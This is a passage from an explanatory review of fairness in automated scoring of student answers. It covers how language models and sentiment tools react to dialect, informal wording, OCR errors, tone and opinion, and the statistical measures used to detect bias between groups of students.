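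Every mathematics answer was also correct, and both models gave most of them near-perfect marks regardless of wording. The experiment therefore can't show how informal wording affects the marks for partly correct answers, where automated and human marks differ most.

Real students' answers help to fill that gap. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025) studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammatical rules. They took 394 answers from ASSISTments, an online platform where US students explain their reasoning on mathematics problems. The platform doesn't record students' backgrounds, so the team chose schools with many African American students.

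Each answer contained at least one of four features of AAVE: double negation, "is" or "was" with any subject, "done" for "did", or "be" for something habitual. A member of the team changed one feature to standard English, for example turning "We didn't get no cards!" into "We didn't get any cards!" GPT-4o then scored both versions from 0 to 4.

The dialect versions scored 0.02 points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher, so a large average penalty for these single features is unlikely. Pairing the answers should have made the estimate more precise, but the interval is about as wide as one from comparing two unrelated sets of 394 answers.

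The edits were also small. Most standardised versions kept other non-standard grammar, and the team left spelling mistakes in place. GPT-4o gave the answers an average of only about 1.4 out of 4, so many of them had little room to fall. At least one edit changed the content. A student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$", which in AAVE means nobody can pay more than 12 dollars, but in the standardised version, anyone can.

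Siedahmed and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which GPT-4 gave essays lower marks for features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), though it was slightly less biased than human markers.

Rewording also seems to do little harm to the accuracy of scores for science answers. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 72B a question, a reference answer, a student's answer and a list of marking categories. They then used software to alter the students' answers, and measured the model's accuracy against expert labels before and after. Paraphrasing either made almost no difference or slightly raised accuracy.

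This is encouraging for students who use their own words, but accuracy is an indirect measure because it would also stay the same if paraphrasing corrected as many marks as it made wrong. Software is also unlikely to produce a paraphrase as unusual as "get zippy".

### Synonyms, misspellings and misread handwriting

Deng and colleagues found the largest drop in accuracy when the software replaced words with synonyms. The two examples they print suggest that accuracy fell because the replacements changed or garbled the meaning, not because the model required the expected vocabulary. In one, the software turned a student's correct answer, "The motor will go on", into "The alarm will go off." The model correctly rejected the new answer. In the other, a clear explanation of why topaz is the hardest of several minerals became a jumble that included "none others them same materials". The model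 rejected that too, though its response included the false claim that the student had named quartz.

These two examples show that the experiment mixed changes of wording with changes of meaning, so its result for synonyms isn't good evidence of bias. Two examples are too few to show how often the substitutions changed the meaning. Typing errors, simulated scanning errors and added filler words also reduced accuracy, but by less than the synonyms did.

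Scanning errors matter because many school exams are still on paper. Tan, Zhang and Mu (2024), in *Error Tolerance in Automatic Short Answer Grading with Large Language Models*, used handwritten answers to Chinese-language tests from 410 primary school pupils. Handwriting-recognition software turned the answers into text, but it misread characters, left some out and sometimes included words that pupils had crossed out. The team corrected these errors against the handwritten originals. ERNIE 4.0, a Chinese language model, then scored both the raw and corrected versions, and the team compared its scores with the teachers' marks on questions worth two to four points.

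The model's marks averaged 0.14 points below the teachers' on the raw text and 0.07 above on the corrected text. The recognition errors therefore lowered pupils' marks by an average of 0.21 points for text they hadn't written. Correcting the text also reduced the typical gap between the model's mark and the teacher's, in either direction, from 0.48 to 0.36 points.

The results for reading questions show that a model's average mark can be close to the teachers' even when many individual marks are off. On the raw text, the model's marks were on average only 0.02 points below the teachers'. On the corrected text, they were 0.23 points too high, partly because the model gave credit to answers that had nothing to do with the reading passage. In the raw text, recognition errors had lowered marks by about as much as the model's lenient marking raised them, but not necessarily for the same pupils.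 Correcting the text moved the average further from the teachers' but reduced the typical error from 0.64 to 0.54 points.

### Telling the model to ignore style

Jadhav and colleagues found these penalties even though the prompt forbade them. They conclude that models have learned to associate informal writing with poor quality and that prompting can't fully override the association. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the instruction didn't remove the penalties. It may still have reduced them, but both models received the instruction every time, so there is no comparison without it. Meng and colleagues' results leave the same question open because GPT-4o was always told to ignore language errors.

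Siedahmed and colleagues ran GPT-4o with and without such an instruction, which named the four features of AAVE and told the model not to grade students on them. With the instruction, scores rose by 0.34 points out of 4 for the dialect answers, but they also rose by 0.26 for the standardised answers. The difference between dialect and standardised scores remained statistically insignificant.

The second prompt also changed the rubric. The first prompt required a "complete explanation or justification" for full marks, but the second required only a complete and correct answer. Students often leave out part of an explanation, so the looser rule alone could have raised both sets of marks. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the instruction about dialect.

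The earlier GPT-4 essay experiments suggest that prompt instructions can help somewhat. Describing AAVE and asking the model to treat the essays as if students were writing in their own voice reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it, so style could still affect the mark.

### Where the results agree and clash

Two models were tested on both essays and shorter answers. Qwen 2.5 72B marked down reworded essays but coped with paraphrased science answers. GPT-4o marked down altered essays but not mathematics answers written in dialect. So the choice of model can't fully explain the contrast between essays and shorter answers, and the type of task probably matters. The amount of rewording could matter too, since Siedahmed and colleagues changed one feature per answer, while Meng and colleagues altered at least a fifth of the eligible words.

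Scores can also be stable when questions have no single right answer, as in Walsh and Ivan's test of personal and professional skills. Their scorer's marks changed little when GPT-5 mini rewrote the answers to be easier or harder to read. The originals were at about a tenth-grade reading level and averaged 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. Versions at about a fifth-grade level averaged 3.00, and versions above school level averaged 3.22.

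The simplest versions, at about a third-grade level, averaged 2.89. They were also shorter, at 42 words compared with 54, so some of the small drop in score may reflect lost content. In one case, the rewriting removed words such as "acknowledging" and "efficiency" and took the answer from nearly a twelfth-grade level to below third grade, but both versions scored 4.6.

This scorer's method may partly explain why its results differ from those for Jadhav and colleagues' essays. Its language models check each answer for particular features, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a formula fitted to human marks turns these features into a score. This gives style less opportunity to affect the score than when a model chooses one overall mark. The GPT-5-series models were also newer, which may be another reason, but the experiment didn't test the two explanations separately.

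The experiments also differ in which changes lowered scores the most. Grammar and spelling errors had the smallest penalty in Jadhav and colleagues' essays, while misspelling had the largest in Meng and colleagues'. These results are compatible, because misspelling 20% of all words changes far more of an essay than replacing 20% of its nouns. Informal language had the largest penalty of all, but none of the other experiments tested slang in essays.

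The results for non-native phrasing are harder to reconcile. Such phrasing lowered essay scores by up to 1.35 points with Llama 3.3, but made almost no difference when newer models reviewed research papers. The gap could be due to the newer models, or to the fact that the essays contained mistakes such as misused articles while the papers stayed grammatical.

The largest and most consistent penalties came from invented answers, perhaps partly because the originals were polished and any departure stood out. The real mathematics answers often contained several errors and non-standard forms, so correcting one didn't make the answer polished. Penalties measured on invented essays may therefore overstate what a typical student loses for one more informal phrase, though they could be closer to the score gap between a polished writer and an informal one with the same ideas.

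None of these experiments compared a 2026 model's scores with human marks on both versions of real students' essays. Until someone makes that comparison, the 1.90-point penalty is best read as a result for Llama 3.3 on one set of invented essays. Meng and colleagues advise schools and testing bodies to test a scorer as close as possible to when they use it, because results for any one model soon go out of date.

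## Can the tone or opinion of an answer change its score?

Students' answers can differ in tone, as when one calls an oil spill a tragedy and another lists its effects, or in opinion, as when one essay argues for school uniforms and another argues against them. Some automated scorers respond to these differences by design, because they include a sentiment tool, software that rates how positive, negative or opinionated a text is. Prompted language models lack this tool, but they may still favour a calm answer over an emotional one, or one side of an argument over the other.

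### How sentiment tools work

The simplest sentiment tools look up words in a list of polarity values, which are above zero for words like "happy" and below zero for words like "awful". Rules then adjust the values for context. In *Use of Semantic, Syntactic and Sentiment Features to Automate Essay Evaluation*, Janda describes the rules of VADER, a free tool whose word values come from human ratings. Exclamation marks, capital letters and words like "extremely" strengthen a word's value, "marginally" weakens it, and a negating word shortly before the word usually reverses it. VADER then reports what share of the text is positive, negative and neutral.

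SentimentR, another free tool, gives each sentence a single score. Leaving out its adjustment for words like "but", the formula in Tan, Tan and colleagues, in *Emotional Variance Analysis* (2023), amounts to:

$$\text{sentiment} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_i p_i\,(1+a_i)\,(-1)^{m_i}$$

Here *n* is the number of words in the sentence and *p* is the polarity value of each positive or negative word. The term *a* adjusts that value for nearby words that strengthen or weaken it, so "very good" counts 1.8 times as much as "good". The term *m* is the number of negating words nearby, each of which flips the value's sign. "Nearby" normally means the five words before and the two after.

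Suppose a biology test asks what happens to the fish when fertiliser washes into a lake, and two students answer:

- **Correct:** "It's a disaster: algae spread, die and rot, which uses up oxygen and kills the fish."
- **Wrong:** "Fertiliser is good food for the fish, so they all grow up strong, healthy and happy."

Each answer has 16 words. With an invented word list that gives every negative word −1 and every positive word +1, the charged words are "disaster", "die", "rot" and "kills" in one answer, and "good", "strong", "healthy" and "happy" in the other:

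$$\text{correct answer} = \frac{-4}{\sqrt{16}} = -1 \qquad \text{wrong answer} = \frac{+4}{\sqrt{16}} = +1$$

Polarity measures how pleasant the words are, so it can't show whether an answer is right about what fertiliser does to a lake. A scorer that rewarded positive words would give the wrong answer a higher score and would mark down most accurate history answers about plagues and wars. Rewarding negative words instead would mark down accurate answers on topics with happier outcomes.

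Subjectivity scores measure how opinionated a text is, whichever way the opinion goes. The MPQA subjectivity lexicon, for example, is a well-known list that labels words as strongly or weakly subjective, as well as positive, negative or neutral. Subjectivity scores don't measure correctness either. The sentence "Fish get their oxygen from sunlight" is wrong even though it contains no opinion.

Other sentiment tools are classifiers, which learn from labeled texts, often reviews. A classifier can learn from examples that "not good" is negative, but it also learns how people use words in that kind of text. Beasley, Piegl and Rosen (2021), in *Polarity in the Classroom*, cite a comparison in which accuracy was 80.4% on film reviews, 71.5% on Amazon reviews and 62.5% on tweets. They warn that grading students with a classifier trained on another kind of text could give unpredictable and unfair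 results.

### Sentiment as part of an essay score

Measuring opinion makes more sense for persuasive essays, because stating and defending a position is part of what they are meant to test. In a 2013 handbook chapter, *Automated Sentiment Analysis for Essay Evaluation*, Burstein, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues brought sentiment analysis and essay scoring together. Two years later, in *Scoring Persuasive Essays Using Opinions and their Targets*, Farra, Somasundaran and Burstein wrote that the use of sentiment to predict overall essay scores had still not been studied.

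Farra's team used about 58,000 essays that experts had scored from 0 to 5. The essays came from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The team built one scorer that counted sentiment words and arguing phrases, and another that counted words related to the essay topic. A third scorer linked opinions to their targets to measure how often the writer expressed opinions about the topic and how often they switched between positive and negative opinions of the same thing.

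| Basis of the scorer | Correlation with human scores | Correlation after removing the effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion words | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Topic words | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Opinions and their targets | 0.59 | 0.23 |

Longer essays contain more opinions and tend to get higher marks, which explains much of the correlation between the two. The third scorer's highest agreement with human markers, measured by QWK, was 0.554, compared with 0.553 for a scorer that used only the number of words.

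The most useful of these features counted positive and negative opinions about the topic together, so the features don't reward cheerfulness. But Farra and colleagues note that mature writers often describe opposing views, which can look like switching sides. Their list of arguing phrases also includes "must", "clearly" and "obviously", which earlier research found the most proficient writers use less often. Depending on how it weights these features, a scorer could undervalue a balanced or cautious essay.

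In 2019, Janda added VADER's positive, negative and neutral shares to 20 features of grammar and meaning. The data came from ASAP, a public collection of eight sets of essays written by students in grades 7 to 10. Sentiment alone gave an average QWK of 0.392. The other features alone gave 0.741, and adding sentiment raised that to 0.793.

That gain of 0.052 is probably too high, because the test wasn't fully independent. Janda chose a setting for the meaning features using the same figures that were reported as the final results for the eight sets. Janda considered sentiment vital for persuasive essays, but the average also covers stories and answers about reading passages, so it doesn't show where sentiment helped.

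In 2020, Muangkammuen and Fukumoto trained a neural network to predict both marks and sentiment, but found almost no gain on the same collection. The sentiment labels came from a classifier trained on film reviews.

| What the model learned to predict | Average QWK |
|---|---|
| Essay mark only | 0.762 |
| Essay mark and word sentiment | 0.763 |
| Essay mark and sentence sentiment | 0.751 |
| Essay mark, word sentiment and sentence sentiment | 0.743 |

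Word sentiment raised QWK on four of the eight essay sets, by up to 0.018, and lowered it on the other four, by up to 0.015. The model matched the film-review tool's labels for up to 99% of words but only 70% to 80% of sentences. The authors suggest that the harder sentence task interfered with scoring. These percentages measure how well the model copied the tool, which may itself have mislabeled the students' writing.

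The two results differ partly because the scorers started with different information. Janda's other features were mostly counts and measures of similarity, so VADER added new information. Muangkammuen and Fukumoto's network already processed the words and could learn which ones went with high marks. Language models also process all the words, so a separate sentiment score would probably add little.

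### Grades from journals and peer reviews

A model can also predict a grade from sentiment without directly assessing the work's quality. Tan and colleagues, who set out the SentimentR formula, tried this on 37 journals from a project course at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Students wrote about their work and personal reflections over 13 weeks, and six assessors graded the journals. The team calculated how much the sentiment changed from one part of a journal to another, then trained a neural network to predict one of four grades from those measurements.

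The network was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 58.0% when it used SentimentR's ordinary scores. Always guessing the most common grade would have been right for 17 of the 37 journals, or 46%. But the network had 42 features to learn from and only about 29 journals in each round of training, so it could easily have learned patterns that don't hold for other students.

Grading students by the mood of their writing would be unfair even if mood predicted their grades accurately. Students who struggle with a project may write about it with more frustration, so mood can correlate with grades. But a student who did excellent work during a miserable term would lose marks for being unhappy. Mood swings might help a teacher notice who needs support, but they aren't evidence of what a student has learned.

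Peer reviews are a more reasonable source because their sentiment is about the work. Beasley and colleagues collected over 6,800 reviews of 325 presentations, essays and projects from nine computing courses. Their tool used a list of 250 positive and 187 negative words chosen for these courses. For each review, it averaged the values of the positive and negative words and adjusted the result to a grade scale. It then averaged these results over the 20 to 40 students who had reviewed the same work. The teacher received a suggested grade that combined this average with the scores from a review form.

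In two courses, the sentiment grades and the form scores had a correlation of 0.75. The same reviewers supplied both, so the correlation shows that their comments matched their ratings, not that either was right. The teacher changed only one grade in 324, but seeing the suggestions first may have influenced those decisions.

The choice of word list also affected the grade. One review of an essay scored 3.49 out of 4 with the team's list, and 3.08 and 3.53 with two public lists. The list that gave 3.08 counted "essay" and "eye-catching" as negative. The team also found VADER, the tool Janda used, inaccurate on their reviews.

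Longer reviews tended to be more negative, with a correlation of −0.28 between length and sentiment. A project could therefore get a lower grade because its reviewers were more thorough. Having 20 or more reviewers reduces this risk, but a class with three reviews per project wouldn't have that protection.

### Race, gender and dialect

A sentiment tool's score can also depend on who appears in a text. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, built 8,640 short English sentences from templates. They changed the person in otherwise identical sentences, for example by swapping a name associated with African Americans for one associated with European Americans, or "he" for "she". They ran the sentences through 219 systems from a competition on rating emotion in tweets. Several systems consistently gave slightly higher scores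 for one race or gender.

If a tool like that were used in grading, two stories that differed only in their characters' names could get different marks. The differences were small, and would be smaller still if sentiment were one feature among many. The systems are also much older than current language models, so the result may not hold for newer tools.

The templates didn't test dialect, but the SentimentR formula shows how a dialect could cause errors. "It didn't do any good" contains one negating word, which turns "good" negative. In African American Vernacular English, a student could express the same thought as "It didn't do no good." If the tool counts both "didn't" and "no" as negating words, they cancel out:

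$$\text{"any good"}: \frac{1\times(-1)^1}{\sqrt{5}} = -0.45 \qquad \text{"no good"}: \frac{1\times(-1)^2}{\sqrt{5}} = +0.45$$

The two sentences mean the same thing but get opposite scores. This is a calculation, not a result from students' work, and no study appears to have traced a sentiment tool's race, gender or dialect bias to actual grades.

### Emotional answers and language models

A language model can respond to tone even when it is not given a sentiment score. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes the concern that a model may rate a polite or positive answer above a blunt one with the same facts. An earlier experiment suggests that strong emotion lowers the rating.

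Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to choose the better of two answers to maths and science questions. They then had a model rewrite one answer in an emotional tone and repeated the comparison. In their example, an answer about which of two decimals is larger was rewritten in a frustrated tone to say that the result "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality".

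The models kept their original choice in 65% to 80% of cases, compared with at least 97% when they saw the same pair again unchanged. Adding emotion to the better answer usually made a model less likely to choose it. A cheerful tone had the least effect and a fearful tone the most. A model with this tendency might mark down an anguished answer about the dying fish, though the experiment tested added emotional language, not factual words like "kills".

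*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) repeated the test on eight typed decision models. This newer kind of software returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, which makes it fast and cheap. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, which is worse than random guessing.

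Lukassen and colleagues ran the same bias tests on five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tests covered nine kinds of bias, including tone. The language models were less biased overall than the typed decision models, but they cost 37 times as much to run. A school that chose the cheaper models for marking would need to check first whether tone affects the scores they give.

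Neither experiment used students' answers or asked for marks against a rubric, and a rubric may weaken such preferences. Both answers in each pair were meant to be correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. Theatrical language can make an explanation less clear, so some of the changed choices may have been reasonable. The results are a good reason to test whether tone affects scores, but they don't show how many marks an upset or excited student would lose.

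### Opinions a model disagrees with

Students writing about contested questions may worry that the software will favour one side. Language models often take sides when they write. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined texts by six models on 107 political issues from the 2026 Swedish election. It counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of the model's texts fell into one category, such as supportive or balanced.

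GPT had a clear tendency on 84 issues, but on 77 of them it tended towards neutral or mixed text. Grok mostly wrote in support of the proposal on 50 issues and DeepSeek on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposal. The wording of the proposals may explain part of this. The proposals also pointed in different political directions, so the figures don't show whether a model leans left or right. The differences between models suggest that any effect of opinion on marks could depend on which model a school uses.

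A model that usually writes in favour of a proposal could still recognise a strong case against it when marking, as a good debating judge does. In *Debatable Intelligence*, a 2025 test of how language models rate debate speeches for and against controversial topics, larger models often agreed with human ratings but tended to be more critical, especially of weaker speeches. Overall agreement wouldn't show whether a model was equally severe on both sides or mostly on one.

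Testing for a bias against opinions is harder than testing for a bias against wording. Rewriting an essay that supports school uniforms so that it opposes them also changes its arguments, and the new ones may be better or worse. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) avoids part of this problem by replacing full arguments with bare answers such as "agree" and "disagree". If a model still prefers one, the quality of the argument can't be the reason. But a preference between bare answers might disappear when the model has an argument to assess, as it would in a student's essay.

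For real essays, researchers could compare the gap between machine and human marks on each side of a debate. Suppose essays for uniforms average 3.6 from teachers and 3.4 from a model, while essays against them average 3.7 and 3.1. The model's marks are 0.2 points lower than the teachers' for essays supporting uniforms and 0.6 points lower for essays opposing them, so opponents lose an extra 0.4 points. The teachers may have opinions too, so several markers with different views would make a better standard. No study appears to have made this comparison with real students' grades, and it remains unknown whether language models give lower marks to opinions they tend not to express.

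## How is unfairness between groups measured?

Comparing machine and human marks can also reveal a bias against groups of students, but only if researchers make the comparison for each group separately. In this invented example, a teacher and a machine mark 1,000 answers out of 4:

| | Answers | Teacher's average | Machine's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English learners | 100 | 2.00 | 1.73 | −0.27 |
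| Other students | 900 | 2.50 | 2.53 | +0.03 |
| **All students** | 1,000 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 0.00 |

The overall averages match because a small gain for 900 students cancels a large loss for 100. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) doesn't reveal the loss either, because it is calculated without regard to who wrote each answer.

### The standardised mean difference

The usual check is the standardised mean difference (SMD), which divides a group's average gap by the spread of its marks:

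$$\mathrm{SMD}_g = \frac{\bar{M}_g - \bar{H}_g}{s_g}$$

Here *M̄* is the group's average machine mark, *H̄* is its average human mark and *s* is a standard deviation. If the machine and human marks both have a standard deviation of 0.9 in each group, the English learners' SMD is −0.27/0.9 = −0.30, and the other students' is +0.03.

Researchers define *s* differently. Matthew Johnson and Daniel McCaffrey, in a chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's *Advancing Natural Language Processing in Educational Assessment* (2023), describe a common version that combines the spreads of the human and machine marks. They suggest using the human spread alone when machine marks replace human ones. Other researchers first rescale both sets of marks to the same overall average and spread, then compare the group averages. These versions can give quite different results when the machine's marks are bunched together,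 so researchers should state which one they use.

The best-known limits come from a 2012 framework by David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer, summarised by Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*. For a whole set of answers, the QWK between machine and human should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. The SMD should be between −0.15 and 0.15 for the whole set, and between −0.10 and 0.10 for a single group. If the standard deviation is 0.9 marks, an SMD of −0.10 is equivalent to taking one mark from about one student in eleven.

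No new fixed limit appears to have replaced 0.10. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans Scoring Systems and the Risk of Bias* still gives 0.10 as an example, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* lists SMD among its measures, alongside exact agreement and QWK. But Johnson and McCaffrey, following 2021 guidance from the testing company ETS, recommend setting a limit for each test based on the stakes, how much the answer counts towards the total score, and whether a human also marks it.

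### Three regression measures

SMD shows only a group's average gap. In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019), the authors propose three measures that separate different kinds of unfairness. They tested them on 26,710 spoken answers from an English test, with equal numbers of test-takers from six native languages. The measures work the same way for written answers. All three start with the error on each answer, which is the machine's mark minus the human's:

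$$e_i = M_i - H_i$$

**Overall score accuracy** shows whether the machine is equally accurate for every group. Researchers square each error, so that a mark too many counts the same as a mark too few, and then use regression to predict the squared errors from group membership alone. The resulting R² is the share of the variation in squared errors that group membership accounts for. An R² of zero means that the average squared error is the same in every group.

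**Overall score difference** shows whether the scorer favours some groups. It uses the same regression, but without squaring the errors. If half of a group's answers get one mark too many and half get one mark too few, the scorer is inaccurate for that group but doesn't favour or penalise it on average.

**Conditional score difference** shows whether the machine treats groups differently when their human marks are the same. One regression predicts the error from the human mark, and another predicts it from the human mark and group membership together. The measure is the increase in R²:

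$$\text{conditional score difference} = R^2(e \text{ from } H \text{ and group}) - R^2(e \text{ from } H)$$

R² can be low even when a small group has a serious problem. In the invented example, if QWK is 0.80, the overall score difference is only 0.024, even though the English learners' SMD is three times the usual limit. English learners are a tenth of the students, so their loss accounts for little of the total variation in errors. Researchers therefore need to report each group's gap as well as R².

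Wilkens and colleagues used all three measures on eight scorers of French essays by language learners. They found no bias by language, gender or task across the full set of 27,683 essays. Among the 791 essays on which two human markers differed by two levels, the highest values for language were 0.20 for overall score accuracy, 0.15 for overall score difference and 0.11 for conditional score difference. They also found no bias on 961 other essays, each marked by at least nine people.

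The higher values may be partly due to chance, because those 791 essays were spread over ten test runs, or about 80 per run. With eight groups and 80 essays, an ordinary R² averages about 0.09 even if group membership has no effect. Loukina and colleagues report an adjusted R², which corrects for this.

They also tried the measures on artificial scorers whose workings they knew. One gave random marks, another added random noise to the human mark, and a third based its marks only on the test-taker's native country and the country where they took the test.

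| Artificial scorer | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marks | 0.020 | 0.189 | Not significant |
| Human mark plus noise | 0.003 | 0.058 | Not significant |
| Countries only | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.207 |

The scorer that used only people's countries did best on overall score difference because it gave everyone from a country roughly that group's average mark. This would be grossly unfair to individuals, but only the conditional measure clearly showed this unfairness.

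The scorer that added noise had no information about language, yet German speakers' SMD was −0.13 and Japanese speakers' was +0.11, both outside the usual limit. The regression that produced its marks pulled them towards the middle of the scale. This lowered the marks of German speakers, who had the highest human average, and raised those of Japanese speakers, who had the lowest. When Loukina and colleagues selected answers so that every group had the same distribution of human marks, all of this scorer's SMDs fell below 0.02.

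### Why the same human mark can mean different things

Comparing students with the same human mark seems to solve this problem, but it creates another if human marks are noisy. Test theory treats each human mark as a true score plus random error. The true score is the average mark that an answer would get from all the markers who could have scored it. Reliability is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences in true scores:

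$$r = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of marking errors}}$$

If two markers work independently and make equally large errors, the correlation between their marks estimates this reliability.

Suppose that group A's true scores average 3, group B's average 4, and human marks have a reliability of 0.8 within each group. A student in each group gets a 4 from a human marker. The best estimate of each student's true score lies between the student's mark and the group's average:

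$$\text{expected true score} = \text{group average} + r \times (\text{human mark} - \text{group average})$$

$$\text{Group A}: 3 + 0.8(4-3) = 3.8 \qquad \text{Group B}: 4 + 0.8(4-4) = 4.0$$

A 4 is above average for group A, so more of the group A students who get a 4 had a generous marker than a harsh one. In group B, generous and harsh errors balance out at 4. A machine that gave every student their true score would therefore average 3.8 for the group A students who got a 4 and 4.0 for those in group B. It would appear to score group A 0.2 points too low, even though it treats both groups identically.

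The apparent gap is the same at every human mark, because it depends only on the reliability and the difference between the group averages:

$$\text{apparent gap} = (1-r)(\mu_A-\mu_B) = 0.2 \times (3-4) = -0.2$$

More data won't remove the gap, because it doesn't come from too few students. The same artefact can also hide real bias. If the machine gave group A 0.2 points too many, the comparison would show no gap.

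Loukina and colleagues treated the human marks as correct, but the correlation between two markers was only 0.66. The formula gives a rough idea of how much this noise could have affected the results for their real speech scorer. They compared each group with Spanish speakers:

| Native language | Human average compared with Spanish speakers | Gap expected from noise alone | Gap reported at the same human mark |
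|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.43 | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| Arabic | −0.18 | −0.06 | Not significant |
| Korean | −0.29 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Chinese | −0.32 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Japanese | −0.63 | −0.21 | −0.33 |

The expected gaps hold if reliability is also 0.66 within each group and the machine's marks rise by one point for every one-point rise in true score. Reliability within groups is probably lower, which would make the expected gaps larger, while a machine that pulls marks towards the middle would make them smaller. Noise alone could still produce most of the reported gaps, and only the Japanese speakers' gap is clearly larger than expected.

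Matching students directly doesn't avoid the artefact. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) weighted students' essays so that the compared groups had the same human marks, and found that a fine-tuned model slightly widened some of the differences already present in those marks. A fair scorer would produce the same pattern if the human marks were noisy, so this result needs to be corrected for that noise before it is treated as bias.

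### Correcting for noisy human marks

The corrections need a sample of answers that two people have marked independently. The differences between their marks show how much random error a single mark contains.

Errors-in-variables regression uses this information to correct the comparison. In the example, the machine's marks rise by only 0.8 points for each extra human point within a group, because part of the extra human point is marking error. An ordinary regression uses that slope to allow for the difference between the groups:

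$$\text{uncorrected gap} = (3-4) - 0.8(3-4) = -0.2$$

Dividing the slope by the reliability gives 0.8/0.8 = 1, the rate at which the machine's marks rise with true scores. The gap then disappears:

$$\text{corrected gap} = (3-4) - 1(3-4) = 0$$

Johnson and McCaffrey also describe a structural equation model, which treats the true score as an unseen quantity behind both the human and machine marks:

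$$H = T + \text{marking error} \qquad M = a_g + b_gT + \text{scoring error}$$

For each group *g*, *a* shows whether the machine adds or removes marks regardless of true score, and *b* shows how strongly its marks rise with true scores. The researchers fit the model twice. The first version lets *a*, *b* and the spread of the machine's errors differ between groups, and the second uses the same values for all groups. If the first version fits significantly better, the machine treats students with the same true score differently depending on their group.

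This model can detect problems that a single average gap misses, such as lower accuracy for one group. But its usual significance test assumes that the marks are roughly normally distributed.

Johnson and McCaffrey tried both methods on a simple scorer for three reading questions, with about 16,000 to 18,500 answers to each. The structural equation model flagged all three questions, while errors-in-variables regression flagged only the first and third. The largest gap between any two ethnic groups was about 0.05 points on the first question, 0.06 on the second and 0.22 on the third. With this many answers, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, so its size matters more than whether it is significant.

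*Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) describes a third method, which combines each student's human and machine marks into a single number that contains all the information they provide about the true score. Researchers can then compare groups without treating the human mark as exact. It isn't yet clear which of the three methods works best in practice.

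All of these methods correct only for random error. If human markers are prejudiced against a group, the group's true scores, as defined here, will include that prejudice.

### When fairness criteria conflict

Even with good data, the measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a machine pulls its marks towards the overall average of 3.5:

$$\text{average machine mark} = 3.5 + 0.8(\text{true score} - 3.5)$$

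Students with the same true score get the same machine mark on average, whichever group they belong to. The groups' average machine marks are 3.1 and 3.9, compared with average human marks of 3 and 4.

| Comparison | Group A compared with group B |
|---|---|
| All students, machine minus human | +0.20 |
| Students with the same human mark | −0.16 |
| Students with the same true score | 0 |

The machine appears to favour group A in the first comparison but penalise it in the second. Loukina and colleagues' real scorer showed the same kind of reversal. Relative to human marks, German speakers scored 0.11 points lower than Spanish speakers overall, but 0.16 points higher when the comparison allowed for the human mark.

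Other conflicts remain even when researchers know every true score. Johnson and McCaffrey discuss three definitions of fairness from machine learning:

- **Independence:** the distribution of machine marks is the same in every group.
- **Separation:** students with the same true score have the same distribution of machine marks, whatever their group.
- **Sufficiency:** students with the same machine mark have the same distribution of true scores, whatever their group.

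They reject independence for educational tests, because groups can differ in what they have learned. Separation and sufficiency both seem reasonable, but a scorer often can't satisfy both. Suppose a machine passes 90% of students who deserve to pass and 10% of those who don't, in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 100 |
| Deserve to pass | 20 | 80 |
| Deserve to pass and do | 18 | 72 |
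| Don't deserve to pass but do | 8 | 2 |
| Share of passes that are deserved | 69% | 97% |

The machine satisfies separation, because students who deserve the same result have the same chance of getting it. It doesn't satisfy sufficiency, because a pass is much less trustworthy in group A than in group B. Stricter scoring for group A would make its passes more trustworthy, but deserving students in that group would then be less likely to pass than those in group B. The conflict disappears if the machine makes no mistakes or if the same share of each group deserves to pass.

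Developers face a similar choice when they build a scorer. Loukina and colleagues compared their standard speech scorer with two alternatives. One used a separate model for each native language, and the other left out features that differed between language groups even when human raters had given the speakers the same mark.

| Scorer | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|
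| Standard | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| Separate model for each language | Not significant | 0.135 |
| Without the features that differed most | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The separate models matched each group's average well, but they could give different marks to equally skilled speakers of different languages. Removing features reduced those differences but made the group averages match less well. The figures for equally skilled speakers include the effects of noisy human marks, so they may exaggerate the unfairness, but the trade-off is still visible.

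Separation is the better main criterion for a test that compares students. Two students who deserve the same mark should get it regardless of their group. Johnson and McCaffrey note that educational testing already uses this principle to look for biased questions. Overall differences still matter when a machine replaces human markers, because a school may compare this year's group averages with last year's.

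### What a sound audit reports

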